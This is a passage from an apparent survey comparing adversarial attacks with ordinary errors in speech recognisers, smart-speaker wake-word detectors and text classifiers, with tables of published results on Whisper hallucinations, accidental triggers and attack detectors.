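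Olivier and Raj used a single noise level and fixed attack sizes. Their table shows that a recogniser can resist noise and still be vulnerable to attack, but it doesn't show how small a perturbation can cause an error. A direct test would find, for each recogniser, the noise level at which 1% of transcripts change and the smallest perturbation that changes a transcript.

### Sentences nobody spoke

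In ordinary use, Whisper sometimes writes whole sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke and colleagues documented this in *Careless Whisper* (2024), using more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence, and 38% of those inventions were harmful because they perpetuated violence, made up associations or implied false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity.

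Even at a rate of one in a hundred, a hospital or court that transcribes thousands of recordings would end up with many such sentences. They are hard to spot because they read like normal speech, and they barely change the word error rate of a long transcript.

Researchers have since tested recordings that contain no speech, where any text is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, a later version of the large model. On a different set of clips, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found 86.88% for the same version and 72.63% for Whisper small. The rate evidently depends heavily on the clips and settings, so we can't infer from these figures how often a user will see invented text. In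 *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, four recent recognisers other than Whisper wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise.

### Would an attack have given warning?

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes Whisper's hallucinations on audio without speech as "accidental" adversarial example attacks. The label fits in one respect, because attacked recordings and silent ones can produce the same text. In a Portuguese example from *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), the speaker says that the train reached the station ten minutes late, but Whisper's transcript of the attacked recording credits the subtitles to the Amara.org community and thanks the viewer for watching. Whisper can also produce subtitle phrases when a recording contains no speech, probably because it was trained on captioned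 videos.

This suggests that both failures end the same way, with Whisper unable to use the sound and outputting phrases that were common in its training data. But the causes differ, because a silent recording contains no words, while people can still hear every word in a well-made attack. Studying the attack might reveal what Whisper outputs when it can't use the sound, but not that a long pause in an interview is enough to cause the failure. The universal segment even causes the opposite failure, making Whisper output nothing when someone is speaking.

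*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison. The researchers ran a range of recognisers on attacked recordings and on ordinary ones from homes, courts, meetings and medical consultations, with up to 1,000 recordings of each kind. A language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each transcript contained invented text. Its judgements matched a person's 60% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 71% of the time, so small differences in the results mean little.

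Whisper large-v3 had nearly the same word error rate on the attacked recordings (33.3%) as on the home recordings (32.4%), but the attack produced a different mix of mistakes. GPT-4o mini found invented text in 49.8% of the attacked transcripts, compared with 15.8% of the home ones.

Accents are another test, so the table compares GLOBE, a collection of English read in many accents, with clean audiobooks and attacked recordings. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini found invented text in conversational speech.

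| Recogniser | Word error rate, audiobooks | Word error rate, accented speech | Word error rate, attacked | Invented text, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 2.2% | 3.4% | 33.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 2.0% | 23.3% | 31.7% | 32.1% |
| HuBERT large | 2.2% | 23.4% | 109.8% | 2.4% |

Whisper and Qwen2-Audio looked about equally good in the audiobook and attack tests, but Qwen2-Audio made nearly seven times as many errors on accented speech and invented text four times as often in conversation. HuBERT was by far the worst of the three under attack but invented the least text in conversation. Its poor result under attack may be partly due to how the attacked recordings were made, since a perturbation usually works best on the model it was designed for. Even so, these attack results are a poor guide to which recogniser serves accented speakers or avoids inventing sentences.

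The pattern is again more regular within the Whisper family. Whisper tiny had a word error rate of 88.0% on the attacked recordings and 54.7% on accented speech, much worse than large-v3 on both. Someone could have predicted from an attack that the smaller version would do worse, but they could also have predicted it from the ordinary audiobook scores, which were 7.6% for tiny and 2.2% for large-v3. An average over GLOBE can't show which accents a recogniser handles badly. Two recognisers with the same average may perform very differently on the same speaker, and only recordings labelled by accent would show this.

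One attack by Olivier and Raj did expose a weakness that affects speakers of some languages more than others. The multilingual versions of Whisper identify the language before they transcribe it, and a very small perturbation can make them choose the wrong one. At 45 dB, this raised the word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. The effect was smaller for Italian and English, for which Whisper had far more training data. Developers could have guessed from the hours of training data that Whisper would be weaker in Armenian, but the attack pointed to a specific step, language identification, whose ordinary mistakes they could count.

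### Attacks that still sound like speech

An attack might tell us more about ordinary speech if it changed how the speech sounds instead of adding noise to it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, try this in four steps:

1. A speech encoder turns each short stretch of the recording into a list of features, which carry information about the sounds and the speaker.
2. The attack changes these features, by at most 10% of their overall length.
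3. A vocoder, a network that generates audio from such features, turns them back into a waveform.
4. The gradient shows how to change the features further so that Whisper small finds the correct transcript less likely. A penalty discourages jumps between neighbouring stretches and extra high-frequency sound.

After 50 rounds, which take about ten seconds per recording, the word error rate of Whisper small rises from 4.75% to 75.43%. Ten volunteers who transcribed the same kind of audio had a word error rate of 5.47%, so the recordings are still valid. When the volunteers heard the recordings without the originals, they found no significant distortion in 92% of them.

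These examples also transfer to other models and to loudspeaker playback better than most perturbations do. Liao and colleagues made them using only Whisper small, but they raised the word error rate of Whisper large to 52.96% and that of a HuBERT recogniser to 39.80%. When 100 utterances were played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones, the word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech played the same way. The attack is untargeted, which helps it transfer.

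The recordings sound natural, but they may not represent how people speak. When Liao and colleagues ran the procedure without the part that tries to cause errors, the word error rate was only 6.6%. Passing speech through the encoder and vocoder therefore causes few errors, and the rest come from the particular features the search selects. Real speakers may never produce that combination of features. But the features carry information about pronunciation, so the attack could conceivably be related to trouble with accents. Training on these examples and then testing on accented speakers would help to show whether it is.

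A much simpler attack, which needs no gradient or search, is closer to an ordinary situation. Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021), whose paper shares the title *Audio Adversarial Examples* with Carlini and Wagner's, played a recording backwards and laid it over the original at a lower volume. With the reversed copy 15 dB quieter than the speech, DeepSpeech's word error rate rose from 13% to 35% and Kaldi's from 32% to 48%, while that of human listeners rose from 7% to 10%. Background speech is common, though not reversed, and a recogniser that mistakes reversed speech for part of the message may also make errors when a second person is talking. The study supports this idea, but it had only seven listeners and used recognisers that are now old, so it provides little evidence about current systems.

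### What adversarial training does to ordinary errors

Training on attacked recordings has mostly made recognisers worse at clean speech, which is some evidence against a shared cause.

Companies often take a public speech recogniser and train it further on their own recordings. Nafez and colleagues did this with four recognisers in each of three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), then attacked the twelve resulting models with untargeted perturbations made using only the public versions. The table gives the average word error rates over the twelve models.

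| Further training | Clean speech | Attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings only | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| With standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| With TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Standard adversarial training generates new perturbations against the recogniser as it learns. TransferBreaker mainly uses perturbations that also work on the public version, because those are the ones this attacker can make. This protects the recogniser better and reduces its accuracy less. However, an attacker who copies the whole training procedure can still raise the word error rate to between 37% and 49% in Polish and Portuguese.

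Both methods raised the error rate on clean speech in all twelve combinations. The average rise under standard adversarial training was 3.9 points, so users who face no attacker would see about a quarter more wrong words. Nafez and colleagues ran each combination only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all twelve.

Liao and colleagues found more mixed results. Four kinds of adversarial training raised Whisper small's word error rate on clean English from 4.75% to between 5.70% and 5.86%. In Mandarin, the share of wrong characters fell from 6.29% to between 5.22% and 5.87%. However, the adversarially trained models had learned from the main Mandarin training set and the comparison model only from the smaller development set, so the extra speech could explain the whole improvement. The training protected mainly against attacks of the kind it used. In English, it reduced the error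 rate under a standard waveform attack from 61.06% to less than 10%, but the error rate under the speech-like attack was still at least 67%.

A defence that adds random noise before transcription has a similar drawback. When Olivier and Raj tried it on Whisper base, the word error rate under attack at 35 dB fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the rate on clean speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%.

These figures are for clean speech, and Ford and colleagues' argument mainly predicts better recognition in noise. Adversarial training could make a recogniser better in a noisy kitchen but worse in a quiet office, and both effects might partly share a cause with attacks. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often people use the recogniser in noisy places.

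Repairs aimed directly at invented text have so far reduced accuracy on speech by less. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that changing a few of Whisper's attention heads removed over 80% of its inventions on recordings without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal representations, which cut large-v3's rate of invention from 86.88% to 27.33% with a small rise in errors on speech. Both repairs started from ordinary sounds that had made Whisper invent text and didn't need adversarial examples.

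## Smart speakers that wake by mistake

The attacks that hide a chosen transcript in a recording search among all possible waveforms, but a search can also be limited to words and phrases that people say. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues did this in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), looking for phrases that smart speakers confuse with their wake word, the name (such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri") that tells a device to start recording. They call a sound that wakes a device by mistake an accidental trigger.

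Some of the accidental triggers collected came from television and recorded speech, so they are ordinary errors. Others came from a deliberate search through a dictionary, which makes them adversarial examples. Comparing the two sets gives some idea of whether the search finds the same errors that occur in ordinary audio.

### Two checks

A smart speaker has to analyse every sound in the room with very little computing power, so a small model on the device checks only for the wake word. Schönherr and colleagues gained full access to an Amazon Echo and found that its model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes. The device scores each sound between 0 and 1, and if the score is above 0.57, it lights up and starts sending audio to Amazon. The threshold drops to 0.43 during music or a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out.

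A higher threshold would reduce accidental triggers, but the device would also fail to respond to its owner more often. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft therefore use a larger recogniser on a server to check the same audio for the wake word. If it finds none, the server signals the device to stop. By then the Echo has sent at least one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the server makes the same mistake, the device can easily send ten seconds or more.

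### Thirteen days of recordings

Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker. Four were Amazon Echo Dots set to different wake words. The researchers played 13 sets of English recordings, each 24 hours long, and used light sensors to log when a device lit up. They played every set twice, then replayed each suspicious passage ten times to confirm that it could wake the device. Two people checked that each passage didn't contain the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

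| Wake word | Television (120 hours) | News (96 hours) | Read speech (72 hours) | Dinner parties (24 hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 31 | 22 | 46 | 1 | 100 |
| Computer | 31 | 9 | 37 | 3 | 80 |
| Echo | 18 | 4 | 21 | 0 | 43 |
| Amazon | 38 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 67 |
| OK/Hey Google | 3 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 23 |
| Hey Siri | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Cortana | 94 | 44 | 59 | 1 | 198 |
| Four Chinese and German speakers | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 24 |

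The triggers included "a lesson" for "Alexa", "OK, cool" for "OK Google" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Six hours of environmental noise produced no triggers, but a ringing phone and a car horn in television shows each woke an Amazon device.

The dinner parties are the closest of these recordings to ordinary conversation at home, and the devices rank differently on them. Cortana had by far the most triggers overall but only one at dinner, while Google had seven. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the low dinner counts to fewer words per hour, but that can't explain why Google and "Amazon" did worse there than on television. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a test with television audio may not show which device is best for a home where people mostly talk.

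For many wake words, about half of the triggers also passed the server check. Microsoft's server was much stricter, accepting only 8 of Cortana's 197 triggers. These shares are approximate because the researchers mostly inferred the server's decision from whether the light stayed on for at least two seconds. Schönherr and colleagues give two examples from *Game of Thrones* on their project page that woke "Alexa". "A letter" passed both checks, while "We like some privacy" passed only the device's check.

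### How far is "commuter" from "computer"?

The second method starts from a pronouncing dictionary, which lists the sounds in each word. It counts the changes needed to turn the wake word into another word:

distance = (*s* × substituted sounds + *d* × deleted sounds + *i* × inserted sounds) / number of sounds in the wake word

The weights *s*, *d* and *i* set how much each kind of change adds to the distance between two words. To choose them, Schönherr and colleagues had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the devices, which produced 826 triggers. They then looked for weights that put the triggering words as close as possible to the wake words, and settled on 1.46 for a substitution, 1.30 for a deletion and 0.24 for an insertion, so an extra sound matters much less than a missing one.

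"Commuter" and "Peter" had both woken the device set to "Computer" during the recordings. With these weights, their distances are:

| Word | Sounds | Changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer | K AH M P Y UW T ER | None | 0 |
| commuter | K AH M Y UW T ER | P deleted | 1.30 / 8 = 0.16 |
| Peter | P IY T ER | K, AH, M and Y deleted; UW becomes IY | (4 × 1.30 + 1.46) / 8 = 0.83 |

This calculation treats all sounds alike. The full method weights each sound separately, since swapping one vowel for another should matter less than swapping a vowel for a consonant. To estimate these weights, the researchers altered one sound at a time in the transcript of a recording and measured how much this lowered a speech recogniser's score for how well the transcript fitted the recording.

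They tested the distance by tuning the weights on eight wake words and predicting triggers for the ninth. The table shows how many of the 100 nearest dictionary words woke the device, first with every change weighted equally and then with the full method. For the last column, they took single words, pairs and triples from transcripts of the dinner parties, and had the synthetic voices read the 100 nearest of each.

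| Wake word | Nearest 100 words, equal costs | Nearest 100 words, full method | Nearest 300 dinner phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 9 | 24 | 22 |
| Computer | 17 | 32 | 38 |
| Echo | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Amazon | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| OK Google | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hey Google | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hey Siri | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Hey Cortana | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| Cortana | 13 | 10 | 18 |
| **Total** | **56** | **96** | **132** |

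Distance is a useful guide for "Alexa", where 24 of the nearest 100 words woke the speaker. Fewer than 2 in 100 randomly chosen words would have done so, even if all 826 triggers had been for "Alexa". For Cortana, the full method did worse than the version with equal weights, and neither version found any triggers for Google. The dinner phrases that woke a speaker included "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri".

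Schönherr and colleagues announced a public dataset of more than 1,000 verified triggers. The journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), reports more than 350, which is the safer figure to cite.

### What the list misses

The success rates above don't measure how many of the real triggers the search would find. Before testing the distance, Schönherr and colleagues discarded 571 of the 826 triggers because no choice of weights could place them among the 500 words nearest to their wake words. The nearest-100 lists contain 96 of the remaining 255, or 38%, but only about 12% of the original 826. All the triggers were single words read clearly by a synthetic voice, which should be the easiest case for a method based on dictionary pronunciations.

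The paper doesn't match the crafted phrases against the triggers found in recordings, but the dinner party recordings allow a rough comparison. They woke the Google speaker seven times, while the transcript search found one phrase for it. That phrase could explain several of the seven if people repeated it, as they might with "OK, cool". For "Alexa", there were 22 crafted phrases and one trigger in the recordings.

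Other studies also found triggers that sound little like the wake word. *LeakyPick* (2020) reports 89 words that reliably woke an Echo Dot, 52 of which were at least three changes away from "Alexa" by a coarser measure of pronunciation. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played television to seven smart speakers and found many activations with no clear similarity to the wake word. They often couldn't reproduce an activation by reading the subtitles aloud, and suspect that the actor's voice, the background music and the room, which a list of words leaves out, all contributed.

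The crafted list therefore covers some of the accidental triggers, mainly the near-rhymes, and probably misses most of the rest.

### When people say the phrases

A phrase that wakes a smart speaker in a synthetic voice may not wake it in a human one. In *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, Siegert (2021) asked people to record themselves at home saying the 89 crafted dinner phrases for Amazon's four wake words. He played 5,251 usable recordings by 76 people to an Echo Dot, and 150 of them (2.9%) woke it, with only 35 of the phrases ever doing so.

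The low rate may be because most of the people recorded weren't native English speakers, or because Amazon had updated the device since the original tests. But in this small sample, no group appeared immune or especially prone to waking the device by age, sex or first language. The clearest difference was that recordings that woke the device tended to vary more in pitch. Siegert had expected the opposite, because people usually speak to machines in a flatter voice.

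The dinner phrases came from real speech, and the crafted phrases are representative in the sense that people could say them. Whether the device wakes depends on how someone says the phrase, so a crafted trigger raises the risk of a mistaken wake but doesn't reliably cause one.

### Searching among words or among waveforms

Carlini and Wagner's attack worked on every recording, but a dictionary search for triggers can fail. The search found 32 triggers among the 100 words nearest to "Computer" and none for Google's wake words, and Google's speaker also woke much less often in the recordings. These results could show a manufacturer that "Computer" is a poor choice. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake phrases, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort.

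The narrow search can't find the car horn, the ringing phone, a waveform that an attacker has computed, or invented words. *FakeWake* (2021) searched among strings of letters and found 965 triggers, many of which are not real words. An attacker could put invented words in an advert, but they would rarely come up in conversation. In that study, too, plain sound distance failed to separate the strings that woke a device from those that didn't.

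*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested fake wake words on devices from Amazon, Google, Apple and Samsung, and all of them responded to some. But the successful fakes sounded so much like the real wake words that people might confuse them too. If a person would also have heard "Alexa", the device may not have made an error, and the fake may not be a valid adversarial example.

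Developers could also use near-rhymes as training data. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) proposes finding the words most easily confused with a wake word and using them to fine-tune the detector. Counting accidental triggers before and after this training would help show whether accidental and crafted triggers share a cause.

### How often it happens

The number of phrases that can wake a device doesn't determine how often it wakes. That also depends on how often people say each phrase:

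false activations per day = sum over all phrases of (times said per day × chance of waking the device)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household says "OK, cool" 20 times a day and the phrase wakes the device 1% of the time. That causes an activation about every five days. A phrase that wakes the device 80% of the time but comes up once a month causes one about every five weeks. A search that ranks phrases by acoustic distance from the wake word would still put the second phrase first if it sounded closer. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* makes a similar point, that the name "Anne" would be a bad wake word because people say "and" so often.

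The best-known estimate of the overall rate comes from Dubois and colleagues, who played 134 hours of television containing just over a million words of dialogue. Their highest figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, is for one Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during one show, *Riverdale*. Across all 134 hours, the worst device was the Cortana speaker, with 54 separate activations, or 0.40 an hour. Even this is probably too high for a single viewing, because it combines activations from two playings of each episode, and most didn't repeat. The rate per hour played must be between 0.20 and 0.40.

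The two television studies found very different activation rates for Apple's HomePod. Dubois and colleagues found 51 activations in 134 hours, and Schönherr and colleagues found 9 in 312 hours, a rate about 13 times lower. Schönherr and colleagues excluded activations that never recurred in ten replays, which explains part of the gap. But a sound that wakes the device one time in ten has about a 65% chance of waking it at least once in ten replays, so differences in the programmes, the software or the volume probably matter as well. Activations that did not recur still matter for privacy, because people at home usually say things only once.

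Dubois and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to the television material they played. Televisions are on in many homes, so these inputs are real, but the rate of mistaken activations from a household's own conversation could be quite different. *Narcos* had the most activations per word, many of them during Spanish dialogue, and the researchers suspect that unclear or accented speech raises the risk.

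*Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tests a filter on 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which human labellers marked 1,309 (36%) as unintentional. The 36% isn't a rate of false activation, because the set was assembled to test the filter and may contain far more mistakes than normal use does. The filter learns from what users do after an activation and suppresses the assistant's response when the speech seems to have been meant for someone else. It runs after the speech is transcribed, so it can stop an unwanted answer but not the false activation.

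## Detectors of adversarial input and ordinary mistakes

The voice-assistant filter looks for ordinary mistakes, but most research on detecting bad inputs has aimed to catch attacks, so that a system can reject an altered input or pass it to a person. An attack detector that also flagged the model's ordinary mistakes would be worth running even where attacks are rare. Whether a detector does this depends on what it measures. Some detectors respond to odd wording, some to answers that change when the input changes slightly, and some to low confidence.

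### Reading a sentence's embedding

Much early work on detection dealt with images, and *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (2022) reports that image detectors worked poorly when applied to text. One of these detectors measures how far an input's internal representation is from those of ordinary inputs in the nearest class, and another measures the model's uncertainty about its answer.

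The paper attributes this to a difference in how attacks on text and images change a model's input. An image attack can change every pixel value slightly, but replacing a word replaces the whole list of numbers that represents it. In a test on tweets, replacing six words moved the numbers entering the model by a straight-line distance of about 50. An artificial attack that changed those numbers directly, without needing to produce real words, moved them by about 5 and fooled the model nearly as often.

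The larger disturbance spreads through the model. Its encoder summarises a text as 768 numbers, called an embedding, and the classifier needs only a few combinations of these numbers to choose a label. An attack has to change those combinations, but it also shifts others that the classifier hardly uses. This leftover shift is the residue. The detector multiplies each number *eᵢ* in the embedding by a weight *wᵢ* and adds the results:

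P(attack) = σ(*w*₁*e*₁ + … + *w*₇₆₈*e*₇₆₈ + *b*)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The detector learns the weights and the constant *b* from ordinary texts and attacked copies of them.

The table compares it with other detectors by F1 score, which is defined differently here than for reading comprehension. Here F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags. Half of the test texts were attacks, so a detector that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67.

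| Text | Attack | Residue | Word frequency | Distance from ordinary inputs | Uncertainty | Improbable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25 synonyms | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Tweets | 6 synonyms | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| News | 40 synonyms | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 25 synonyms | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Spoken English tests | 3 added words | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

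The residue detector did best on four of the five attacks, but some of them are easy to spot. Replacing forty words with synonyms can change most of a short news item. In the spoken tests, the attack added the same three words to the end of every answer, so a simple text search would also have found them.

The detector seems to have learned more than a list of suspicious synonyms. After training on synonym swaps in tweets, it scored 0.81 on an attack that added words instead. It also worked on images when each pixel could take only four values and the attack had to jump between them. It scored 0.84 on the larger of two such attacks. It scored 0.68 on normal images with small continuous changes, about the same as flagging everything. This supports the explanation that large jumps in the input leave the residue.

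The study doesn't separate the classifier's ordinary mistakes from its correct answers. The film review classifier got 6.2% of unaltered reviews wrong, and the test counts those reviews as clean, so a detector that flagged them would have scored worse. There is also no obvious reason for an ordinary mistake to leave a residue, since the residue lies mostly in combinations of numbers that the classifier doesn't use.

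### Rare words and improbable sentences

Attacks that swap synonyms tend to replace common words with rare ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this for PWWS, a synonym attack, in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. In long film reviews, the words PWWS replaced typically appeared about 1,000 times in the training data, and the substitutes about 80 times.

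Their detector reverses the process by replacing each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning. It then runs the classifier again and flags the text if confidence in the first answer has dropped by more than a set amount. In one example, the PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a positive review of a romantic comedy, and the classifier labelled the review negative with 56.3% confidence. When the detector restored the common words, the classifier was 99.9% confident that the review was positive, so the detector flagged it.

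This method caught 76.4% of the PWWS attacks on long reviews and wrongly flagged 9.3% of ordinary long reviews. For short reviews, the figures were 65.6% and 11.4%. Because the method checks whether the classifier's answer depends on rare words, it could also flag a review for a dialect word, a technical term or a typo. Some of those false alarms might be useful, because a classifier that changes its answer when "gallus" is replaced with "bold" may have handled the Scots word wrongly. Mozes and colleagues measured false alarms only on film reviews, so they give no rate for dialect.

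Another approach ignores the classifier and asks how improbable a language model finds the text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p* over all the words)

Here *p* is the probability that the language model assigns to each word, given the words before it. If the model typically assigns the next word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Typos, dialect and a language learner's grammar all raise perplexity, whether or not the classifier's answer is wrong.

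In the residue study, perplexity did no better than flagging everything, but that test used an older language model. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 10% of ordinary texts. Perplexity caught 76.1% of TextFooler's attacks on news but only 30.9% of BAE's. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and BAE's substitutes come from a language model, so they look probable.

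### Cutting a recording short

A speech recogniser should transcribe the start of a recording in much the same way whether or not it hears the rest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, turned this into a detector:

1. Transcribe only the first part of the recording.
2. Transcribe the whole recording, and keep the same length of text from the beginning.
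3. Compare the two transcripts by word error rate, and flag the recording if they differ too much.

Suppose an attacker has hidden "open the front door" in a recording of someone saying "the train was late again today". A speech recognizer transcribes the whole recording as the attacker's sentence, but it may transcribe the first half alone as "the train was" or nonsense, because the attacker calculated the perturbation for the complete recording.

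The method scored 0.930 against Carlini and Wagner's attack on audiobook recordings and 0.936 on Common Voice. Each score is the chance that a random attacked recording looks more inconsistent than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method also flagged all the CommanderSong examples that Yang and colleagues tested.

This kind of detector measures how unstable a transcript is, and transcripts of ordinary speech can be unstable too. On a noisy phone line, a recogniser may need later words to work out earlier ones, so cutting the recording short would change the transcript. The recogniser is also likely to get such recordings wrong, which gives the detector a better chance of finding ordinary mistakes than one based on perplexity.

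### One attack in ten thousand inputs

Most of these tests contain equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs, which makes the detectors look far more useful than they would be in most deployments. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, including one attack and 500 on which it makes an ordinary mistake. The detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If its flags have nothing to do with ordinary mistakes, the expected numbers are:

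| Input | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary mistake | 500 | 25 |
| Correct answer | 9,499 | 475 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **about 501** |

Fewer than 0.2% of the inputs the detector flags are attacks. On a test set where half the inputs are attacks, about 95% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct in this deployment, it could wrongly flag only about one input in 11,000.

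Published false alarm rates are much higher than that. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) describes a rate of about 2% on ordinary texts as very low. That is lower than the 10% that Yin and colleagues allowed, but it would still produce 200 false alarms for each attack. The detector responds to grammar errors and misused words, which also appear in ordinary people's writing.

A larger share of the flags is correct when attacks are common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were attacks, two thirds of the flags would be correct. A site under sustained attack might therefore find the detector worthwhile, at least at first, because attackers who know which detector they face can often adapt to it.

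The detector in the table finds 25 of the 500 ordinary mistakes, no more than a person would find by checking 500 inputs at random. This figure depends on the assumption that the detector's flags are unrelated to mistakes, which researchers can test by examining the false alarms.

### When the false alarms are mistakes

In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) attacked a small model that recognises single spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". Their detector processes each clip in six ways, including MP3 compression and removing very high and low frequencies, and flags the clip if at least two of the processed versions change the model's answer. On a test set in which half the clips were attacks, it caught 91.2% of the attacks, and 93.5% of the clips it flagged were attacks.

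The model correctly recognised 92.7% of the ordinary clips that the detector did not flag, but only 40.4% of those it wrongly flagged as attacks. Most of the false alarms therefore still identified clips that the model had misrecognised.

Judging from the published figures, the detector flagged about 5% or 6% of ordinary clips and caught roughly 30% of the ordinary mistakes. At that rate, it would find about 150 of the 500 mistakes in the example above instead of 25. This is encouraging but rests on only about 57 wrongly flagged clips, each containing a single word. A recogniser that transcribes whole sentences might transcribe an unimportant word differently after compression, and the detector would then raise many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that halving the sampling rate of clean audiobook recordings and then restoring it nearly quadrupled the recogniser's errors.

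The connection is similar but weaker for images. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, flipped each image left to right and measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. The probabilities changed much more for attacked images than for correctly classified ones, but ordinary mistakes were harder to separate from correct answers, so they built a second, more elaborate detector for those. *AdvCheck* (2023) instead uses gradients inside the model, and finds that they look similar for attacked images and for images the model misclassifies without an attack.

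### Checking the model's confidence

The simplest way to look for ordinary mistakes is to flag the model's least confident answers. If a model is right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, then 500 such answers contain about 200 mistakes. Many models are overconfident, but even a rough ranking by confidence would find more mistakes than flags unrelated to them.

A model's confidence score also detects attacks well. Yin and colleagues explain that a typical text attack stops as soon as the label changes, which often leaves the model with low confidence in its wrong answer. They found that some leading attack detectors were mostly detecting this low confidence, and that the confidence score alone usually did at least as well.

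To see what happens without this clue, they also tested attacked texts that the model got wrong with high confidence. The table shows how many attacks on short film reviews each method caught while wrongly flagging at most 10% of ordinary texts. The word frequency method doesn't apply to spelling attacks.

| Attack | Low confidence | Word frequency | Perplexity | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 64.0% | 62.9% | 31.2% | 67.1% |
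| BAE | 45.1% | 37.6% | 19.7% | 45.9% |
| Pruthi (misspellings) | 53.2% | | 29.7% | 55.9% |
| TextFooler, model confident | 31.2% | 61.8% | 41.9% | 62.0% |
| BAE, model confident | 12.8% | 20.4% | 26.0% | 51.4% |

ADDMU, the detector built by Yin and colleagues, hides random words in the text and switches off random parts of the network, then measures how uncertain the answer becomes. It kept most of its performance on the confident mistakes. Two earlier detectors caught 31.9% and 20.7% of TextFooler's confident examples on short reviews. A random detector that flagged 10% of ordinary texts would also catch 10% of attacks, so Yin and colleagues are too harsh in saying that the earlier detectors did worse than random guessing on such texts.

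Some of the attacks that ADDMU missed had changed the review's sentiment, so the classifier's new label was correct and a detector of mistakes should not flag them. Yin and colleagues had crowdworkers relabel the attacked reviews. Of the BAE examples on short reviews that ADDMU failed to flag, 59.7% had changed from positive to negative or the reverse, compared with 13.6% of those it flagged. In one missed example, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen".

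Models also make confident mistakes when no one is attacking them. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested methods for detecting ordinary errors in models that match pictures with text. Every method did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that researchers chose because a classifier got them wrong. The text results are harder to apply to current language models, because Yin and colleagues tested only classifiers such as BERT. They left out models that write text because there is no agreed definition of a successful attack on such models.

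### Asking other models

A model can be confidently wrong about a text that other models classify correctly. In *SEPP*, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021) use this disagreement to look for attacks and ordinary mistakes together. In one example, an older network wrongly labelled an unaltered review positive with 58% confidence, while four other models put the chance that it was positive at between 5% and 12%. An attacked review produced a similar disagreement, with the older network at 68% and the others between 11% and 33%.

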